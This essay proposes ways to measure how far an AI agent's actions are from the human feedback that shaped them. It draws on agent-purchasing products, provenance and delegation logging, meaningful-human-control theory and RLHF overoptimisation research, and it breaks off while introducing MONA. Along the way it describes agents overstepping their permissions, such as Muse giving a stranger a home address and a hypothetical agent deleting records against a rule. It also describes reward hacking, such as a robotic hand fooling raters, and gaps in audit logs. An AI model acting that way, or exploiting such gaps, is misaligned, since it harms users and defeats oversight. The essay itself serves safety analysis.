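# Measuring how far AI actions sit from the human feedback that shaped them

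## What it means for an AI action to be far from human feedback

People shape AI systems by rating outputs, writing down principles, giving instructions, and approving or stopping particular steps. The system then acts, sometimes at once and sometimes after hours of work involving other software and AI systems. "Feedback distance" is a proposed term for how far an AI system's action is from a chosen occasion on which a person gave it input. No standard measure has this name. Researchers already measure parts of this distance under other names (roboticists, for instance, time how long a robot can work adequately without human attention), but they have not agreed on how the parts fit together.

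A chatbot's reply is usually close to human input. When someone asks for help wording a condolence note, the answer arrives in seconds. People very likely compared similar replies during the model's training, and the user can object to the tone before anything has happened outside the chat.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through whatever accounts the user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user closes the chat, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A Dot could therefore choose a product in the evening because of a sentence someone typed that morning, after dozens of page visits that nobody watched.

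Paying is different, at least for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase made through Wallet, the payment feature that Dots use. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. The purchase therefore happens hours after the instruction but seconds after the approval, so any measurement of its distance from human feedback must specify which human input it starts from. The approval may not always come so close to the purchase, because Steele also reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually pre-approve purchases within limits on spending, category or time.

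Amazon already offers something like this. A shopper can ask Rufus, its shopping assistant, to buy an item once it falls to a chosen price (Amazon suggests "Buy this dress when it drops to $75"). The shopper also ticks a box labelled Auto Buy, which Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* describes as the consent step. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, Rufus then checks the price every 30 minutes, and if it falls far enough, Amazon places the order with the shopper's default card and address. The request can stay live for six months, so more than 8,000 price checks could separate the tick from the order. The shopper has 24 hours to cancel after the order is placed.

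### Where human input enters

Some of the input that shapes an AI action comes long before anyone uses the system. The best-known route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

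P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Once the reward model predicts human choices well enough, it scores replies in place of people. The main model writes many new replies, almost none of which people see, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty if the main model moves too far from its starting point.

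The ratings produced a reward model, which helped produce the chatbot, which wrote the condolence note. Each of these steps is a link, and a result's feedback path is the whole chain of recorded things through which human input reaches it. Even the condolence note is three links from the ratings, though it is only one from the user's request.

A second route replaces most of the human raters with an AI. Developers write principles, such as that a reply should not help someone commit fraud, and a model picks which of two candidate replies better fits each principle. These picks train the reward model, as human choices do in RLHF. The path now starts with a principle written by a person and is one step longer, because the AI rater's judgment comes between that person and the reward model. The extra step may not make the result worse, since a clear principle applied by a decent AI rater may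 convey what people want better than the clicks of a tired contractor.

In mathematics and programming, developers often use rewards that a program computes by comparing an answer with a known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. People chose the problems and wrote the tests, or at least chose the process that generated them, but there may be no human judgement after that. A model that passes the tests without doing the job still gets the full reward.

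The remaining inputs arrive while the system is in use. They include prompts, both the user's own and the standing instructions that a company writes for its product, and approvals, which vary in how much they cover. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and an approval card may offer "Allow once" or, for some personal accounts, "Always allow". Choosing "Always allow" lets later actions of the supported kinds run without asking again, so one click could be the only approval behind an email sent months later.

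Users can also give feedback by interrupting. Keverenge reported that Dots come with an Activity View, where the user can watch ongoing work and redirect it. A lack of interruptions is hard to interpret, because the user may have looked and been content or may have been asleep.

Each of these is a feedback event, meaning one occasion on which a person gives input meant to shape an AI system's behaviour. Proactive assistants make it harder to tell which event led to a given piece of work. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a Dot discovers that a television the user bought weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user may never have asked for this, so the nearest human input before the approval might be a general remark about saving money, or just the decision to connect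 an email account.

### Agents, tool calls and delegation

People who build and study agents disagree about what "agent" means. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. For measuring distance, it is enough to describe an agent as a software system, built around one or more AI models, that works in a loop. It takes in information, acts, checks the result and repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it, whereas a standard chatbot waits for the next prompt.

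An agent interacts with the world through tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search, a payment service or a program that edits files. A tool call is a model output that runs one of these functions. An action is one thing the agent does outside its own text, usually a single tool call. Writing the condolence note isn't an action by this definition, though emailing it would be.

An agent can also start or call on another agent, known as a subagent, to do part of its task. Passing on the work is called a hand-off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives an example in which a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot requests information from an agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. This sequence of person,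 chatbot and medical agent is a delegation chain. The medical agent may receive only the chatbot's version of the question, so if the chatbot leaves out an allergy the person mentioned, the medical agent won't know about it.

### What one could measure

The simplest measure is a count, either of the links on the feedback path or of the actions an agent has taken since a person last gave it input. Lag is the time between a feedback event and an action. Influence is how much the action, or its probability, would have changed if the feedback event had been different or absent. These three measures cover most of what people seem to mean when they call an AI system far from human input. Evidence on how AI systems fail gives reason to add a fourth, coverage, which is how closely the situation of an action resembles the situations in which people gave feedback.

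An action can be far from human feedback by one measure and close by another. An Auto Buy order may come six months after the shopper ticked the box, which is a very long lag for consumer software. But influence and coverage are both very high, because there would be no order without the tick and the shopper named the exact item and price. Now suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a project, and five minutes and sixty tool calls later it is deleting files from a folder the programmer forgot to mention. The lag is tiny, but I suspect most people would worry more about this case, and coverage is the measure that distinguishes it from the first.

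### Why this is neither autonomy nor capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user's involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant gives feedback and direction to an agent that plans and carries out the work itself. At the top two levels, the user is an approver, then an observer.

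Two agents at the same level can act at different distances from human feedback, because a level describes an agent's design and distance describes one action in one run. Imagine two agents whose users are both approvers, but whose actions differ on all four measures. The first finds a train ticket and books it ten seconds after the user says yes. It would not have done so if the user had said no, and ticket bookings were common in its training. The second works for a purchasing department, where a manager approved its plan on Monday. On Thursday, a subagent two hand-offs down orders parts from a supplier whose website is unlike any the raters saw. The subagent would have ordered the same parts even if the manager had crossed out half the plan.

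The two ideas also differ because the essay allows a user to be another AI, as in the medical example. A subagent that checks every step with the agent above it therefore has low autonomy by this definition, even if no person has looked at the work for a week.

Distance from human feedback is also separate from capability, meaning what a system can do. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, while a weak one may do simple sums unattended all day. Forlini reported that OpenAI now routes Dots' tasks to different models, some of them cheaper to run than its top one. The same task could therefore run on a stronger or weaker model with the same instruction, approval and lag, though the path through training might well differ because each model has its own history. A short distance also doesn't guarantee meaningful human control, an older and more demanding idea about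 whether people can really steer a machine and answer for it.

### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that actions further from human feedback fail more often. An action fails when the AI does the task badly or does something the person did not want.

There are decent reasons to expect this. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training against it favours whatever scores well, including replies that score well by mistake. Instructions lose detail when one agent restates them for another. They also become outdated, since the shopper who wanted headphones in May may have received a pair in June. A model that behaves well in situations like those people rated may behave differently in situations nobody thought to rate.

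Small chances of error add up over a long run. If each action has a 99% chance of staying within what the person wanted, and errors are independent and permanent, a run of 100 actions has only about a 37% chance of staying on track throughout. This estimate is too pessimistic for real agents, which can catch and repair some of their mistakes. A person who checks in halfway can also repair mistakes, but an agent acting far from human feedback misses those corrections.

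An incident from September 2026 illustrates how an AI action can be far from human feedback. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had agreed to a deal, given a buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about it (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). At first it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb later said that a standing message setting had allowed it, but that he had expected another approval before any visit (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*).

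If that account is right, the main problem was coverage. Robb had agreed to let software answer buyers, and Muse applied that agreement to a situation he had not pictured, a stranger at his door. Lag mattered less, since Robb had started Muse only about a day earlier, and his permission had plenty of influence, because it let the messages go out. A single story can't show that such failures become more common with distance, but it suggests that measuring elapsed time alone would have missed the problem.

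Task difficulty could also make the hypothesis look true even if distance has no effect. Long tasks put many actions between a person and the result, but they are also harder, so agents would fail at them more often even with someone watching every step. People also tend to leave an agent alone once it has earned some trust, or when little is at stake, which would make distant actions look safer than they are. And when someone approves an action without reading it, the measured distance shrinks but the action stays the same. A fair test has to specify which human input distance is measured from, then compare actions of similar difficulty and stakes at different distances.

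## Choosing which human input counts and recording its path to the action

Suppose that at minute 0 the manager of a company's customer database asks an AI agent, the coordinator, to clean up duplicate records but to delete nothing without her approval. At minute 12, after 14 actions, the coordinator shows her a plan that mentions no deletion, and she approves it. The coordinator then hands the task to a cleaning agent, which hands it to a database agent. At minute 50, action 60 of the run deletes 1,200 records.

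In this invented case, the measured distance depends heavily on which human input is the starting point. The deletion comes 60 actions and 50 minutes after her rule about deletion, but 46 actions and 38 minutes after her approval. If she had sent a message at minute 49 asking how things were going, the deletion would also have come one minute after human input, but that correct figure would not be useful.

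### Drawing the path

To draw a feedback path, make each recorded thing (a message, a plan, a tool call) a point, and draw an arrow from one point to another if the first went into producing the second. The result is a directed graph, a network whose connections run one way. It contains this path from her rule:

her rule → coordinator's plan → message to cleaning agent → message to database agent → deletion

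Each arrow is a link, so the rule is four links from the deletion, and two of those links are hand-offs. More generally, the link distance between a feedback event *f* and an action *a* is

d(f, a) = the number of links on the shortest path from f to a

If no path exists, the distance is infinite. Her approval has its own path to the deletion. It released the first hand-off, so it joins at the message to the cleaning agent and is three links away.

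The definition uses the shortest path because a run can contain several. If both hand-offs had included her original message word for word, an arrow would run straight from her rule to the deletion, and the link distance would drop from four to one. That would be an improvement, because the database agent could read the rule directly instead of relying on two retellings. But the link distance would still be one if the agent read the rule and ignored it.

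Link distance is only a suggested measure, but the kind of graph behind it is well established. *PROV DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where things came from, includes an example that shows the limits of counting links. A painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painting session used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. Derivation requires a chain of use and production, but some influence must also pass along the chain, and W3C doesn't specify how to establish that. Her rule may be like the unused paint. If the coordinator left it out of the plan, the rule didn't influence what followed, although the four links show how it could have.

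The count also depends on how detailed the graph is. PROV puts an activity between one document and the next, so the coordinator's planning *used* her message and *generated* the plan. If the delete command is also treated as a document, her four links become eight PROV relations. W3C lets each application choose its own level of detail. That suits record-keeping, but link distances from two systems are comparable only if both count the same kinds of things.

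### Why the nearest human input is a poor default

The simplest convention, starting from the last thing a person typed, would link almost everything an agent does to a human input, whether that input was a careful specification or the word "continue". SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington collection of 665,453 agent steps from Claude and Codex, divides each session into requests, which run from one user input to the agent's final response. Within a request, each step starts from either the user's input or a tool's result, so every step has a human input before it.

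Human text can also be close to an action without being feedback on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made through the company's API. Claude judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. The researchers checked its classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words because the agent is moderating or analysing them, such as a customer's complaint in a record the agent is checking for duplicates.

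A better convention is to start from an event relevant to the choice at issue. One test is whether the person could have used that event to tell the system to choose differently. Her rule passes easily. The progress question at minute 49 fails, unless the agent's answer would have revealed the coming deletion in time for her to stop it. Her approval is borderline, because she could have struck out a deletion step if the plan had contained one. Two annotators might well disagree about it, so it makes sense to report both starting points.

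The choice of event also needs to be stated, because it depends on the question. The relevant event is her request if the question is why the agent touched the customer database at all, and her rule if the question is why it deleted records, even though both arrived in the same message.

### Commands, rules, approvals, silence and labels

A command applies until the requested action is done. A rule applies to a whole class of actions until someone withdraws it, so the passing of 50 minutes shouldn't weaken her rule. An approval covers what the person saw when she gave it, which here was a plan without deletions.

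Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, classify feedback in reinforcement learning by whether it is instructive (what to do) or evaluative (how well the agent is doing), whether it is direct or indirect, and whether it comes before the agent acts, in real time, or afterward. If she gives the run one star at minute 55, after the deletion, no arrow can lead from her rating to the deletion, so the link distance is infinite. The rating could still shape later runs if a developer trains on it.

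Feedback also has a target. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers, classifies feedback along nine dimensions, and formalises feedback as measured values attached to a target. In the customer-records case, approving the delete command would have been feedback on a single step. Approving the plan was feedback on a segment, the steps the plan listed. A star rating at the end covers the whole episode, so someone has to work out which of the 60 actions the rating applies to. Metz and colleagues call matching feedback to actions "a challenge in itself".

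Silence is hard to put on a graph because it leaves no record. A reasonable convention would count it as human input only if the system told the person what it was about to do and gave her time to object, and the log records that she saw the notice. The notice then becomes a node on the graph with an arrow leading out of it. Without a notice, the 38 minutes of silence after her approval wouldn't count.

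Training labels also contributed to the deletion, since raters' choices helped shape how the model treats instructions. These labels affect how the model handles prohibitions in general but hardly concern these particular records. They reached the action through a reward model and a training run rather than through messages.

### The last command or the aim behind it

Philosophers were debating a version of this choice before today's agents existed. They call the goal meaningful human control, a phrase from arguments about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the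 system's design or use to understand what it can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it.

A feedback path helps with tracing but isn't enough to establish it. The graph can show that the deletion leads back to the woman who made the request, but not whether she knew that an agent two hand-offs away had the power to delete records. If she didn't know, she would not meet the condition.

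The hard part of tracking is deciding which reasons count. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders them from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour, such as an intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and usually further off in time, such as a plan to get home safely. Social norms and laws are more distal still.

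Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's main example is the 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot when it hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, so in that sense it obeyed him. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car had no way to act on that intention once its sensors had missed the lorry and he wasn't ready to take over. They suggest that a car built to track that more distal reason could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane after he failed to react to its repeated warnings.

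The argument is probably stronger for AI agents than for cars. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an agent generates its course of action while it runs, whereas an ordinary program executes one that a developer specified in advance. A command therefore leaves much of the agent's course of action open, and the agent can stay close to the command at every step and still produce a result its user would reject. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and she considers mentoring them a serious part of her job. She might well have approved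 each refusal separately and still object to the pattern.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a simple example of a policy for handling such conflicts. The system ignores any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then follows the most proximal reason that remains. Suppose the database agent's latest order was to remove the duplicates. Her rule counts as more distal because it constrains the whole job, so the agent would follow the rule and keep the records.

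Relying on more distal reasons also causes problems. In another example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a tired driver called John tries to drive past a crash. His car takes control, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because a duty to rescue is more distal than his wish to go home. They say they aren't necessarily advocating such cars, but the example shows how easily the most distal reasons can stop being the user's own. Distal aims can also support the wrong action. The aim behind the cleanup was a database without duplicates, and deleting 1,200 records might serve that aim very well.

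Researchers also disagree about whose reasons these are. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for meaningful human control* that if the relevant reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they apply to everyone alike, then we can't assign responsibility by tracking them. "Don't destroy useful data" looks like such a reason. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons to track are those a person has because of her role, such as being in charge of the customer records. This seems a fair answer, though they accept that it limits their account to cases where somebody holds such a role.

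All this makes distance harder to measure. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use proximity only to rank reasons, not as an absolute value. In their example, an operator on Earth steers a Mars vehicle away from a crater. The operator's intention is as proximal as intentions get, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. A short lag therefore doesn't indicate which kind of reason a system is following. Distal reasons also often have no date or exact wording, and Baum and colleagues think nobody could list them completely.

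Their partial remedy is a "normative agenda", a document that a person writes before the agent starts and revises after inspecting what it did. The agenda sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must return to a human. Each item becomes a feedback event with a text and a date, so a measurement can start there, but the graph omits whatever the person didn't think to write down.

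The case for distal reasons is persuasive about what people want from an agent, but it doesn't give a way to calculate a distance. A written rule is a decent compromise. The rule about deletion governs every action in the run, unlike her last command, and it has exact words and a timestamp, unlike her wish to keep good customer data. It is therefore the better main starting point for measuring the distance to the deletion, with the approval reported beside it.

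### What a log must hold

Measuring any of these paths requires a log whose entries are linked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record of one agent calling another. The record contains an ID for the whole workflow, an ID for this piece of work (a "span"), the ID of the parent span that started it, both agents' identities, a timestamp, the permissions granted and the outcome. Following the parent IDs back from the deletion leads from the database agent to the cleaning agent and then to the coordinator, a path with two hand-offs. If the log also includes every tool call and human message, its timestamped entries can be used to count the actions and minutes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides a common format for recording agent operations as spans.

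Parent IDs show which piece of work started which, but not the content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as reasoning traces that include rejected plans and the effect of retrieved information. To measure feedback distance, the log also needs a separate entry with the exact text of each human input and, for an approval, the version of the plan that the person saw. Otherwise, nobody could later check that the plan she approved at minute 12 mentioned no deletion.

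Authority and information can reach an action by different routes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from. If someone had typed "delete all copies of this entry" into the notes field of a customer record, and the database agent had taken it as an instruction, the delegation graph would still run from the woman through three agents to the deletion. Only the provenance graph would show that the idea of deleting came from the notes field.

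PROV can express both. Besides use and generation, it can record delegation through a relation called ActedOnBehalfOf, in which one agent carries out an activity for another agent, who keeps some responsibility for the outcome. These agents can be people or software. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to workflows that AI agents steer, because earlier extensions for software agents predate these systems and lack some concepts they need.

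Another record of delegation comes from access control. OAuth is a standard that lets software act on a user's behalf with a token in place of the user's password. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a token name the software now acting and, nested inside that entry, the software that acted before it. In a simplified form, the token that the database agent presents might contain:

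```
"sub": "data-manager",
"act": {
  "sub": "database-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleaning-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" is the person, the outermost "act" is the current actor, and the deepest "act" is the earliest actor. Two earlier actors mean two hand-offs. However, the IETF standard makes earlier actors "informational only", and a service must not consider them when deciding whether to allow a request. The database would check whether the database agent may delete records for this user, regardless of the route the task took. The token also doesn't contain her rule.

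### What is missing in practice

The nested list is also less dependable than it looks. In the draft standard *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending and validating a delegation path over successive exchanges, and they propose six ways to do it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in agent records, which can identify an action's immediate executor but only part of the delegation chain above it.

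The company that supplies the model may not be able to see the path. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had "no reliable way" to link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to analyse customers' tool calls in isolation. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, because that is its own product. If the three agents in the customer-records case each called Claude through the API, Anthropic could see a delete command but not connect it to the rule from 50 minutes earlier. The company running the coordinator is better placed to make that connection, and the Singapore Consensus makes that company responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent across agents.

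A gap like this makes the distance unknown, not infinite. It can also make an action look closer to human input than it is, if someone starts counting from the first human message after the gap.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that work on provenance consists mostly of static logging, with much less on the harder problem of recording what was derived from what. It does mention one design, by Dalugoda, that uses a signed chain to link each agent action to the human authorisation behind it. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), existing rules require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, but there is no equivalent requirement for agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks.

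Even a complete log may not be enough if the organisation under audit wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers what an auditor can conclude when the only record of an approval comes from that organisation. The log could be identical whether or not a person gave the approval, so the auditor can't tell which happened. The remedy is a record that the organisation doesn't write, such as the log of a gateway that every relevant action must pass through. In the customer-records case, the database's own log could show that 1,200 records disappeared at minute 50, but her approval at minute 12 might exist only in a file written by the company that ran the agents.

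## Measuring distance through training

In the customer-records case, other people's judgements had shaped how the model behind the manager's agents treats rules long before she wrote hers about deletion. Those judgements influenced the deletion through training, which a message log doesn't record. Developers can still measure parts of the route from the judgements to the deletion. They can count its links, calculate how much training changed the model, and compare the situations in the training data with the one the agent faced.

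### Counting links

Besides RLHF and its variant with an AI rater, there is a third common recipe, in which developers have an existing model write examples and train a new model on them. If the existing model came from RLHF, the three paths look like this ("policy" is researchers' name for the main model):

ratings → reward model → policy (two links)

principle → AI ratings → reward model → policy (three links)

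ratings → reward model → earlier model → written examples → new model (four links)

Anything the finished model produces is one link further away.

In practice, developers repeat the RLHF cycle (Casper, Davies et al., *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). After a second round, the new ratings are two links from the current policy, but the first round's ratings are three links away because they reach it through the first policy. Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's ratings, which leaves one link.

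The bigger problem is that two links can lose very different amounts. Some loss occurs before the first link. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, argues that a rater's click can reflect anything from a stable preference to no preference at all. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose raters saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the raters and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object.

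*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the last link can also magnify an earlier mistake. In the standard theory, training multiplies a reply's starting probability by e^(s·r), where *r* is the reward model's score and *s* is how strongly training favors higher scores, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and the reward model mistakenly scores the worse one 0.2 higher. The trained policy then produces the worse reply 55% of the time with s = 1 and 98% of the time with s = 20, even though the ratings, the reward model and the number of links are the same in both cases.

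A link count also doesn't show how much any particular rating changed the model, which is what influence functions try to estimate.

### How far training moves the model

The best-studied continuous distance in training is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of reply *y* before training and π(y) its probability afterward. Then

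KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible replies. A model that training left unchanged has a KL of 0. One that used to split evenly between two replies and now always gives the first has a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 (all logs here are natural).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as KL grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models and checked the result against the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

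They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* replies and the small reward model picks its favourite. This changes no weights, and its KL follows from *n* alone: log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.2 for two replies and 5.9 for a thousand. The other way was reinforcement learning (RL), which does change the weights. In both, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, even while the small reward model's score kept rising. The name for this is overoptimisation. With *d* as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

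best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

RL: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-*n* formula, the gain is 1.6 at *d* = 2, peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5, falls back to 1.6 at *d* = 8 and reaches zero at *d* = 10. Any further optimisation makes the replies worse than the starting model's. These coefficients are chosen only for easy arithmetic. A *d* of 5 means a KL of 25, and best-of-*n* would need roughly 200 billion replies per prompt to reach it. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 replies, a KL of about 10, and the formula, which they had chosen using at most 1,000 replies, still held there.

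The RL formula peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when *d* ≈ 2.7 and falls to zero at *d* ≈ 7.4. Each method needs its own fitted coefficients. Using the β of 0.1 from the best-of-*n* example in the RL formula would move the peak to *d* ≈ 8,100.

KL measures distance from the starting model, so a model with a KL of 0 has learned nothing from its raters. In this experiment, though, KL also roughly measures how well the reward model's training data covers the policy's replies. The small reward models learned from comparisons between the language model's own replies, and the further training moves the policy, the less its new replies resemble those. Gao and colleagues expect this mismatch to account for most of the β term. If longer answers tended to be better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after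 extra words stop helping.

KL divergence is a very rough measure of how far training has moved a model. Gao and colleagues found that RL increases KL far more than best-of-*n* does for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL to compare methods. They also note that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while barely increasing KL. For example, if a model used to give a disastrous reply to one prompt in 10,000 only one time in a million, and now always gives it, its average KL would be only about 0.0014 nats if nothing else changed.

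Their formula also gives a reason to collect more human feedback during training. Suppose developers split the same total distance into *k* equal stretches and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gain rises by βd log k. In the RL example above, four stretches would raise the gain at d ≈ 2.7 from about 1.4 to about 3.2. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and the formula must break down for very large *k*.

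### What later work changed

The rise and fall has held up well, and this overoptimisation occurs even in methods without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits policies trained directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgments replacing the gold reward.

The hope that one KL value would be safe for models of different sizes has held up less well. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports less consistent results from a training method that doesn't penalise movement away from the starting model. At similar KL values, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not immediately collapse.

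The most useful revision concerns how much feedback stands behind the reward model. Gao and colleagues varied this amount but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and *K* is the KL the policy may use. While K is below log M, more optimisation helps. Beyond that point the policy has used up what the comparisons can teach, and going further risks overoptimisation. Ignoring constants, a KL of 10 is too far for a reward model trained on 600 comparisons (log M = 6.4) but acceptable for one trained on 300,000 (log M = 12.6). Those 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only about 40%.

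Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M across that same range, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For the smallest reward model they trained, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while plain log M explained 99.0%. The evidence for the square root is stronger for their two larger reward models. They optimised by best-of-*n* and by reweighting sampled replies, so the law has not yet been tested with RL training or human raters. Even so, it suggests that a KL figure reported without the number of comparisons is nearly meaningless as a measure of distance.

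### Replacing an expert's judgements

People who casually describe AI as "far from human feedback" often assume that something is lost whenever a machine judges in a person's place. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) measured how much is lost on two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model, so the results apply to human experts only by analogy.

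Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded samples, and the resulting improvement was the ceiling for comparison. Ye and Benton then trained the policy against a proxy reward model about as capable as the policy itself. They periodically collected new expert feedback on the policy's latest outputs and used it to update the proxy. The table shows the share of the ceiling improvement that each approach recovered.

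| Task | How the proxy learned from the expert | Improvement recovered | Expert samples, compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | It didn't | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories | Grading guidelines in its prompt | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100% | 3 times fewer |
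| Research plans | It didn't | 39% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Research plans | Grading guidelines in its prompt | About 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Research plans | Fine-tuning | 100% | 10 times fewer |

The fine-tuned proxies added a link between the expert and the policy, but with enough feedback this caused no measurable loss. The kind of feedback a proxy learned from seems to have mattered more than the extra link. Most of these proxies learned from the expert's written comments. One learned only from the numerical scores, and although it had as much data as the largest-budget version, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 training steps after every update.

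Fresh feedback also helped less than the βd log k formula might predict when the proxy couldn't make use of it. With guidelines in the prompt, performance barely improved after the first update. Ye and Benton found that the correlation between proxy and expert scores fell as the policy optimised against the proxy. That correlation is a decent candidate for measuring loss at this link, but it isn't a reliable warning sign, because the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

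### Limiting how far one reward reaches

An agent's training adds another kind of distance. If a reward comes at the end of a 50-step task, ordinary RL uses it to strengthen all 50 steps, including early ones nobody would have approved of on their own. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, tested a way to limit how far back a reward strengthens earlier steps.

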